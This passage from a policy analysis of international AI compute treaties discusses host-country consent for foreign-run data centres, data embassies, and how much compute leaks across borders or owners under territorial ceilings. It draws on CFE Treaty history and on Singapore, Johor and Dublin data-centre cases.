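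The UAE could cut the power or take over the buildings. Its position is stronger than Indonesia's would be in Jakarta because its national security adviser, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, controls G42, the local builder, so the government wouldn't have to overcome the company's resistance. But doing either would put at risk the UAE's supply of new chips and its investments in the United States, which Washington could freeze. Both governments therefore have a reason to keep the bargain, and that reason depends more on what each could seize or cut off than on the wording of the agreement.

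### Data embassies

Some governments ask a host to give up part of its power over a site in advance. In a *data embassy*, one state keeps data or servers in another under legal protection similar to that of a diplomatic mission. Estonia and Luxembourg signed the first such agreement in 2017, and it is in force. Estonia keeps copies of important state records, including its population and land registers, in a Luxembourg data centre so that its government could keep working after a cyberattack or an invasion. Luxembourg treats the premises as inviolable, so its officials need Estonia's approval to enter and may not search or requisition the systems.

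Saudi Arabia proposed extending the idea to AI in a draft Global AI Hub Law, which its communications regulator published for comment in April 2025. The draft describes three kinds of hub. A private hub would serve a foreign government, an extended hub would let an operator run a data centre under a foreign country's law, and a virtual hub would let a provider's customers keep their content under the law of a chosen foreign state. A company could thus train a model near Riyadh using Saudi electricity, while another country's courts had authority over the data.

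A promise of inviolability, like the one that protects embassies, would make placing chips abroad more attractive to a government that worries about seizure or searches. The chips would still count toward the host's territorial ceiling, because an embassy is on the host's territory whatever immunities it has. The risk of breakout would also remain, because a host that had decided to break an arms agreement might well break that promise too.

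The larger problem is inspection. Luxembourg can accept not inspecting a room of Estonian backups, because Estonia could do only limited harm with them. If a foreign state ran 100,000 H100-equivalents under the same immunity, the host could not check whether they were training a forbidden model, and international inspectors might need permission from both states. A compute treaty should therefore keep immunity for the content of files but give inspectors access to the chips, their power supply and the records of large training runs.

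### Five countries that did not negotiate

The UAE bargained over its conditions before most of the chips arrived. The United States imposed conditions on Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil in November 2026, after companies had built data centres there. BIS described the countries as posing an "unacceptable risk of diversion", according to *US moves to block China’s remote access to AI chips* (2026), and called the restrictions on overseas data centres a "logical extension" of its existing rules.

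The governments' early public responses were mild. Singapore was reviewing the rule, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026). Malaysia asked the United States in December for the names of companies importing advanced Nvidia chips, which would help it enforce its own rules. None of the five governments is known to have rejected the conditions or told its data centres to ignore them.

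I think that is weak evidence of agreement. Three weeks is a short time for a government to respond, and some may prefer to ask for changes in private while BIS is still accepting comments. A public quarrel could also endanger chip supplies on which companies have already borrowed money. On the other hand, Malaysia's request is consistent with its government wanting to stop smuggling for its own reasons, and some of these countries may dislike the American label more than the checks themselves.

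### Whether the supplier's conditions override consent

Critics can fairly argue that a host's permission means little if the supplier decides which customers may use the site. Under the November 2026 rule, Malaysia can still refuse a campus with Chinese customers, but its approval doesn't ensure that those customers can use it.

The usual reply is that hosts accepted such conditions in exchange for chips they could not make themselves. A country has no right to another country's exports, and it can decline to buy them. The UAE is good evidence for this view. It gave up AI ties with China, received chips, and later obtained better terms by being useful to Washington in other ways. It went from needing a licence to A:5 status in 14 months, which probably would not have happened if it had simply submitted.

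The reply is weaker for the five countries, whose companies had already bought land and chips when the conditions changed. Refusing new American chips now would cost them much more than refusing before they built an industry around them, because they would not recover what they had spent. Chinese suppliers also have few chips to spare.

A treaty could distinguish between these situations. A supplier's conditions would bind a host that had accepted them before the chips arrived, and later changes would apply only to new chips unless the host agreed. The supplier would object that it sometimes discovers diversion after delivery and has to act quickly. An exception when inspectors find evidence of a breach would answer most of that objection. The supplier would have to show its evidence to another party, and general suspicion about a country would not be enough.

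### What the host would be agreeing to

A host country can give meaningful consent only if it knows who will own the chips, who will use them and for what, how anyone can verify this, and what happens when permission ends. A consent document could cover these points as follows.

| Subject | What the host approves at the start | What needs new approval |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | The company that holds the chips, and its ultimate parent | A sale, or a change of parent |
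| Users | Each customer above a set amount of compute | A new large customer, or a sublease |
| Purpose | Training, running finished models, or both, with a limit on training runs | A different use or a larger run |
| Inspection | Who may enter, how often, and which power and customer records they see | Any legal immunity that would restrict them |
| Withdrawal | What stops at once, what may continue for a while, and who receives the chips | Any change to these terms |

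In the Jakarta deal, a permission that named only the owner would have named Indosat. Under these terms Indonesia would also have approved INF Tech as the user, and could have asked whether Fudan University would share the cluster. It would not have needed information about a local business that rented eight chips for a week. If the threshold for individual approval were 10,000 H100-equivalents, a customer just below it would need almost ten months to perform 10²⁶ operations. That threshold would be low enough for a treaty aimed at the largest training runs, as long as the host counted linked customers together, but far too high for a treaty with a limit of 10²⁴ operations.

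Companies would object that each approval causes delay and gives officials a chance to demand favours. They would be right to worry, since a government that can reject any large customer can also use that power to protect a local competitor. Hosts competing for investment might instead approve everyone. A treaty could set minimum terms for all hosts and a deadline for decisions, and let smaller countries ask an international body to do checks they lack the staff for.

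The host country should not be able to waive the treaty's other limits. Requiring its consent protects its interest in what happens in its territory, but its approval does not make a training run any safer for other countries that consider the run dangerous.

### Why withdrawal differs from sending troops home

Enforcement would be much less of a problem for a host country than it was for Moldova in Transnistria. A host can stop a data centre by cutting its power, but Moldova can't make the Russian soldiers in Transnistria leave that way.

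The result is less complete when a renter leaves than when troops do, though. The renter leaves the chips behind but keeps any model it has already copied home, while troops take their tanks with them and can no longer do anything in the country.

Long notice periods make sense for troops, but they could make this worse. Russia gave the required 150 days' notice before it left the CFE Treaty. In 150 days, a renter with 100,000 H100-equivalents could complete about five training runs of 10²⁶ operations, at 29 days each, and in 90 days it could complete three. Permission to train should therefore end as soon as the host withdraws consent, while services for ordinary users could continue for some months.

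Ordinary services need that time partly because the host may depend on them itself. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, has said that Stargate UAE will have enough capacity to connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced models. If the UAE came to rely on it that heavily, shutting off the electricity to punish a foreign tenant would also disrupt its own ministries. The government would then have very good reasons not to withdraw consent, even with a strong legal right to do so. It could keep the threat credible by keeping enough computing capacity elsewhere to run essential services, or by requiring separate buildings for training and for public services.

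The parties also have to decide what happens to the hardware. The owner will want it back, the host may want to keep it as compensation or as a resource, and the supplier's government may have to license its shipment to a third country. If they can't agree, the chips could stay in the host's territory for years, still counting towards its ceiling and within reach of its police. The consent document should set a date by which the owner must remove them, and let inspectors seal them until then.

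A treaty could make withdrawing consent more like sending troops home by requiring renters to keep the checkpoints of a large training run on site until inspectors confirm that the run was within the limits. Every party would have to make this a condition of hosting, and the host would then have a copy of a valuable model as well as the chips to run it.

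## Whether ceilings reduce compute or move it

A renter that loses one host's permission can look for another, and a company that reaches one country's ceiling can build elsewhere. If a ceiling keeps 100 units of capacity out of country A and 70 units appear in country B as a result, *leakage* is 70% and the world has 30 fewer units than it otherwise would. At 100% leakage, the ceiling moves capacity without reducing the total.

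Measuring leakage means estimating what B would have built without the ceiling, which nobody can observe. If B would have added 40 of those 70 units anyway, the ceiling caused only 30 of them and leakage is 30%.

### With a global cap and without one

Suppose a treaty caps the world at 20 million H100-equivalents and demand is high enough to fill the cap. Without any other limit, country A would host 12 million and all other countries 8 million. If a ceiling limits A to 8 million, the other 4 million are built abroad and the total is still 20 million. As long as the global cap is binding, meaning that it is what stops companies from building more, ceilings on countries or regions can only redistribute capacity. If other countries had sites for only 3 million of the 4 million, the total would fall to 19 million and the global cap would no longer be binding.

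A ceiling on A can succeed even with 100% leakage if the parties want to limit what A could seize. Without a global cap, however, it may leave the world's total compute almost unchanged, which matters to anyone who wants less overall.

How much capacity reappears depends partly on what is scarce. If chips are scarce, chipmakers will sell what A can't take to buyers elsewhere, and leakage will be close to 100%. If sites with electricity are scarce, companies leaving A will compete for the few grid connections abroad, and leakage will be lower.

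Total compute also depends on the extra cost of building abroad. Suppose A would have hosted 100 units but sets a ceiling of 60, and demand falls by about 2% for each 1% rise in cost. The total is then 100 ÷ (1 + extra cost)², with the extra cost expressed as a fraction.

| Extra cost abroad | World total | Built abroad | Leakage from the 40 units kept out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 96 | 36 | 90% |
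| 5% | 91 | 31 | 77% |
| 10% | 83 | 23 | 57% |
| 25% | 64 | 4 | 10% |

The sensitivity to cost is a guess. AI companies may be less sensitive than assumed, in which case leakage would be higher in every row. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a year's delay costs a little more than 5% of a data centre's lifetime value. If moving abroad costs about the same, well over half of the capacity would probably reappear there.

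### Tanks beyond the Urals

The CFE Treaty's limits applied only west of the Ural Mountains, and the Soviet Union moved a large amount of equipment east of them before signing. The *Statement of the Representative of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1991) gives the figures for January 1989 to November 1990.

| | Tanks | Armoured combat vehicles | Artillery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved beyond the Urals | 16,400 | 15,900 | 25,000 |
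| Given to units in the east | 8,000 | 11,200 | 1,600 |
| Kept in storage or for replacement and repair | 8,400 | 4,700 | 23,400 |
| Minimum to be destroyed or converted by 1995 | 6,000 | 1,500 | 7,000 |

The first row comes to 57,300 pieces. For comparison, the Soviet Union declared 20,694 tanks still inside the treaty area when it signed.

The other governments learned how much was missing when the parties exchanged data in Vienna, the day before the signing. According to the Federation of American Scientists, US officials put the discrepancy at between 20,000 and 40,000 items. The number of Soviet units open to inspection had also dropped, from about 1,500 to fewer than 1,000.

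The transfers were legal because no treaty was yet in place. A British minister told Parliament in March 1991 that they were still a concern because they created "a potentially threatening stockpile just outside the area" (Hansard, 1991).

The 1991 pledge covered 14,500 pieces, about a quarter of what had moved. The other 75% can't be assumed to be leakage. A US Senate document in the Federation of American Scientists' *The CFE Treaty* gives three reasons for the withdrawals: the Soviet Union was cutting its forces anyway, it had agreed to leave Hungary, Poland, Czechoslovakia and Germany, and its defence establishment wanted to avoid the treaty's destruction requirements. Only equipment moved for the third reason counts as leakage, and nobody has established how much that was.

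The pledge was politically but not legally binding. NATO inspectors could watch destruction west of the Urals, but NATO could monitor it east of the Urals only by satellite, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Reduction Years*. Russia missed the 1995 deadline, citing the cost, and finished destroying the tanks a dozen years after the pledge (Arms Control Association's *Russia Finishes Destroying Tanks*). A Russian general said the delay posed no threat because weather and neglect had made the equipment useless. The same argument would be stronger for chips in a warehouse, because newer chips soon make them obsolete, but it wouldn't apply to chips that companies had moved and were still using.

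The Soviet Union also relabelled equipment that stayed in Europe. It assigned three army divisions to the naval infantry and created coastal defence forces, which together held 933 tanks, 1,725 armoured vehicles and 1,080 artillery pieces. It also gave 1,701 armoured personnel carriers to the Strategic Rocket Forces, and argued that none of this equipment counted.

This dispute was settled more firmly. In its *Statement by the Government of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1991), the Soviet Union made a legally binding promise to cut its holdings by the amount its naval and coastal forces held, and to let inspectors check those forces. Equipment on land would count "irrespective of assignment", with a few exceptions such as the rocket forces' carriers. The Soviet Union could convert 753 of the naval vehicles into a type the treaty did not limit, instead of destroying them.

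A global compute treaty would have no exempt territory like the land east of the Urals, but compute could still move to countries that refused to join. Companies that expected a ceiling on country A could also start building in country B during the negotiations. If the treaty based ceilings on existing stock, governments might instead install as many chips as possible at home before the count to raise their ceilings.

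### Singapore's pause and growth in Johor

Singapore has set something close to a territorial ceiling, although its aim was to save land, water and electricity. It had approved 768 megawatts of data centres in five years, up from 307 in the previous five, according to the Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Written reply to PQ on new data centres* (2021). In 2019 it told the industry that it would pause new ones. By the end of 2021 it had about 1,000 megawatts in operation.

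Singapore's pause ended in 2022, but approvals remained scarce. The country awarded about 80 megawatts in July 2023 and provisionally allocated another 200 in August 2026, according to EDB's *Four Data Centre Proposals Selected as Part of Second Data Centre* (2026). It has no fixed upper limit and rations new capacity mainly through competitions.

Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait, had 10 megawatts at the start of 2021, according to w.media's *Johor*. By May 2026 it had about 897 megawatts installed, according to a figure from the rating agency Moody's in Bernama's *Johor Emerges As Cost-efficient Data Centre Alternative To Singapore*. Larger figures usually include planned capacity. DC Byte's *Johor*, for example, gives 6,521 megawatts, which includes sites under construction and early-stage projects.

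Singapore used to approve about 154 megawatts a year. At that pace, it would have approved about 460 megawatts during the three-year pause. Johor has added 887, which gives a rough leakage estimate of about 190%. If the slow years after the pause are also counted, Singapore's shortfall from 2019 to 2025 is about 995 megawatts, and the leakage estimate falls to 89%. Both estimates assume that nobody would have built in Johor without the pause, which is certainly false.

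Building data centers in Singapore was already expensive, at $14.53 per watt in 2025, second only to Tokyo, according to Morgan Lewis' *Singapore Announces Data Center Capacity Allocation Call* (2026). Johor offered cheaper land and power, tax incentives, and a location close enough to serve Singapore's customers.

Chinese companies also came to Malaysia to rent American chips, a reason unrelated to Singapore. The US rule of November 2026 may show how much of the growth depended on them. In *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026), a former manager of a Malaysian project said that up to half of the future capacity under contract in Southeast Asia "may not happen". If that proves right, a large part of Johor's planned growth came from American export controls and Chinese demand, not from Singapore's pause.

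Some leakage from Singapore still seems very likely. AsiaOne's *Malaysia's resource anxiety tests Asia's fastest data centre build-out* (2026) describes Johor as the $35 billion beneficiary of the pause. According to BusinessToday's *Singapore’s Capacity Constraints Steer Data Centre Growth In Malaysia* (2026), the rating agency Fitch expects Johor to also receive much of the demand that Singapore's latest allocation left unmet.

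Johor has since set limits of its own. In late 2025 it banned two categories of data centre that use extreme amounts of water, and new projects have to show where their electricity will come from. An analyst at the property firm Savills told Reuters that investment may start moving to Thailand. A limit in one country can therefore help cause one in the next, so leakage across borders may shrink as neighbouring countries run out of capacity or become less willing to host data centres.

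### Dublin's limit on grid connections

Ireland restricted data centres by limiting their connections to the electricity grid. In November 2021 its energy regulator set strict criteria for new connections, which worked as "a de facto data centre connection moratorium", according to William Fry's *CRU publishes long awaited final policy on data centre connections*. Just before Christmas, the grid operator EirGrid began telling companies that it would connect no new sites around Dublin until at least 2028 (RTÉ's *Data centre operators getting to grips with EirGrid's Dublin connection moratorium*). Projects already in the pipeline could go ahead, and EirGrid would consider other parts of Ireland case by case.

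Electricity use by Irish data centres almost doubled anyway, from 4,013 gigawatt-hours in 2021 to 7,662 in 2025 (average loads of about 458 and 875 megawatts), based on quarterly figures from the Central Statistics Office (2026). Growth slowed, however, from 32% in 2021 to 10% in 2025. These figures cover the whole country, but most Irish data centres are around Dublin.

A ceiling on installed computing capacity would have had a faster effect than a freeze on new connections. Despite a freeze, a company that has contracted for 100 megawatts but uses only 40 can add chips for years. The Irish regulator, CRU, cites a forecast that contracted demand alone will raise data centres' share of the country's electricity from 22% in 2024 to 31% by 2034.

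Little evidence shows where the blocked projects went. DatacenterDynamics' *Interxion pauses plans for $300 million expansion in Dublin* reports that one operator paused an expansion because of the freeze, but that project may not have moved elsewhere. Some developers might have tried to stay in Dublin by burning gas on site, but the government said that off-grid data centres powered mainly by fossil fuels would go against national policy (Oireachtas, 2024). The Dublin case shows how slowly a local limit can work, but it doesn't provide a usable estimate of leakage.

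### Laws that keep data at home

*The Impact of Data Transfer Restrictions on Data Centre Geography* (Kässi and Lehdonvirta, 2026) studies rules that encourage companies to locate data centres in a country. Many governments restrict sending personal data abroad, which gives companies a reason to process it locally. The study covers 2010 to 2024 and 158 countries, 71 of which adopted rules at least as strict as the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. It compares changes in data centre openings after a country tightened its law with changes in countries that had not yet done so or never did.

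On average, a stricter law was followed by 0.68 more openings a year, about 21% above the earlier level. The standard error was 0.97, so the true effect could easily be zero. In economies where more industries sell directly to consumers, the increase was 1.3 openings a year, or about a third. This result loses statistical significance after a correction for testing several groups of countries, unless the researchers also limit the influence of extreme values.

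Two further tests make it more likely that the laws caused the increase. Cryptocurrency mines, which handle no personal data, showed no similar rise. Openings in neighbouring countries did not fall, so the extra data centres don't seem to have been diverted from there.

The researchers did not test for movement between distant regions. They think it unlikely because delays between continents exceed 80 to 100 milliseconds, compared with less than 20 within a region. This argument is good for services that have to respond quickly but weak for training.

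In their economic model, total compute can also fall while domestic capacity grows. If the law forces companies to use more expensive local computing, they buy less computing overall but do more of it at home. Under a ceiling, companies would instead build less in the limited country and more abroad, and the total would fall only if building abroad cost them more.

### What draws data centres, and how long a move takes

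Companies look for cheap and plentiful electricity, land, quick permits and low taxes, but a place with all of these can still lose projects if it can't get chips. Since the US rule of November 2026, investors in Johor have looked much more closely at whether a project depends on Chinese customers. Being close to customers also helps, though much less for a site that only trains models.

Governments at the destination can also slow the move. In Selangor, another Malaysian state, data centres need 30% local content in areas such as cooling systems. The property firm JLL estimates that causes such as local objections, grid connections and equipment shortages delayed 57% of projects worldwide by at least three months in 2025.

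How long a move takes depends mostly on whether a building with power is already available. In 2024, Elon Musk's company xAI set up its first 100,000 chips in a former factory in Memphis in about four months, which is close to a best case. Johor took more than five years to go from 10 megawatts to about 900, and a developer seeking a new grid connection in Dublin at the end of 2021 faced a wait of at least six years.

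Most leakage would probably come from companies installing new chips elsewhere, and few existing chips would cross borders. At recent growth rates, the chips that exist when a ceiling takes effect would make up a small part of the world's stock within a few years, so a country can lose most of its share without any company dismantling a data centre. An inspector who looked only for chips leaving the country would miss nearly all of the leakage.

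### President Trump's threat of a tax

On 20 November 2026 President Trump threatened to put "a tremendous tax" on US companies that build data centres abroad. He said he had not yet told his officials (ABC News 2026, *Trump says he plans to penalize companies that build data centers*). He gave no rate or starting date and did not say which companies would pay, but he said his administration would not allow a planned data centre in Finland (Mollman 2026, *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*).

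Trump suggested a major tax on U.S. companies that build data centers overseas, but reports from that day describe no bill or order, so it was a threat and not yet a policy. Bragg (2026), in *Trump floats major tax on U.S. companies constructing data centers overseas*, points out that only Congress can impose federal taxes and that Trump did not say whether he would ask it to.

A ceiling on the United States would push chips abroad, while the tax would keep them at home. If a government imposed both, companies would have nowhere cheap to build, and total compute could fall. In the earlier example, a tax that raised the extra cost abroad from 5% to 25% would cut leakage from 77% to 10%.

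Something similar could happen without a national ceiling. American voters sided with limits on data centres in 52 of 53 local and state ballot measures through November 2026, according to Bragg. If communities blocked sites at home and a tax discouraged building abroad, US companies might end up with less capacity, which Trump presumably does not want.

Foreign companies could weaken the tax by building the data centres themselves and renting them to American customers. A tax on owners would then change who owned the sites without bringing them back to the United States.

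### In orbit and at sea

Data centres in orbit or on the high seas would be outside every country's territory, but the known examples have been tiny. In November 2025 the US start-up Starcloud launched a satellite carrying one H100. A campus of 100,000 H100s would need 150 megawatts, about 1,500 times the roughly 100 kilowatts that the International Space Station's solar panels produce. Launch costs may fall and companies have ambitious plans, but nobody could move a campus into orbit today to avoid a ceiling.

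Building at sea is more practical. Microsoft ran 864 servers on the seabed off Scotland from 2018 to 2020, using about a quarter of a megawatt, and later dropped the project. A commercial data centre of about 7 megawatts opened on a barge in Stockton, California, in 2021. Floating power stations of several hundred megawatts already exist, so a large data centre at sea would be expensive to build but plausible.

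Neither site would have escaped a territorial ceiling. Stockton is an inland port, and a country's territory includes the sea up to 12 nautical miles from its coast. Farther out, a ship is under the jurisdiction of the country whose flag it flies, and a satellite is under the jurisdiction of the country that registers it. Treaty drafters could therefore count chips on these ships toward the flag country's ceiling and chips on satellites toward the registering country's. Otherwise a company could anchor a ship 13 nautical miles offshore and connect it to land by cable, and its chips would count toward no country's ceiling. Even with such a rule, countries with unused allowances might sell registrations, because shipowners often choose a flag for convenience.

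### When ownership moves instead

A cap on how much computing capacity each owner can hold gives companies a reason to sell data centers, but not to move them. Suppose a company owns 3 million H100-equivalents and the cap is 2 million. It could sell 1 million to an investment fund and rent them back the same day. Both the company and the fund would comply with the cap, and the company's engineers would still train the same models on the same chips.

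Leakage between owners, defined the same way as leakage between places, is 100% here. It is also much faster, because lawyers can transfer a site to another owner in weeks, while a company needs months or years to build one in another country. The closest precedent is the Soviet naval divisions, whose tanks stayed in Europe and changed only the command they belonged to.

A sale is harmless if the buyer takes over the chips and uses them independently, but some sales would change the owner only on paper while the seller kept using the chips. Inspectors would have to trace owners and read leases to tell the two apart. If the cap applied to countries, sales within a country would not reduce its count, but a company could still sell its chips to a foreign fund and rent them back.

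### Rules that could limit both

The 1991 settlement suggests some rules that would work against moved buildings as well as moved ownership. Others come from compute proposals.

| Rule | If the chips move | If the owner changes |
|---|---|---|
| A baseline date before talks begin | Chips moved after that date still count toward the country they left | Chips sold after that date still count toward the seller |
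| Room at the destination | The new host must have unused allowance | The new owner must have unused allowance |
| One count whatever the label | Ships, satellites and military bases count | Subsidiaries, funds and leasing companies count |
| Use after a sale | No effect | Chips count toward the seller for as long as it rents them |
| Conditions on new chips | Suppliers refuse countries that stay outside the treaty | Suppliers refuse buyers that are over their cap |

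A baseline date would have caught the Soviet transfers, because the parties had exchanged an earlier set of data in July 1988. A baseline for compute should apply for only a few years. Otherwise a country could remain responsible for chips that left long ago, and a company that had sold a data centre for good reasons would never regain the room under the ceiling.

The rule about room at the destination does the most to limit leakage between members, but it can't stop companies from building in countries that haven't joined. The CFE Treaty addressed a similar problem by letting a party withdraw if another party built up weapons outside the treaty's scope enough to pose an obvious threat. That clause may discourage relocation, but it is a drastic means of enforcement because a party that uses it leaves the treaty.

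Conditions on new chips would be stronger, because almost any country that wanted to host displaced computing, as Johor has, would need to buy chips from the United States or its allies. The conditions would probably work better over ten years than over thirty, since countries outside the treaty might eventually make their own chips.

If the parties also want to reduce total computing capacity, they could limit chip production, as the MIRI draft allows. As long as inspectors can find every factory, a production limit fixes the supply of new chips, so one country can get more only if another gets fewer, and the total no longer depends on leakage.
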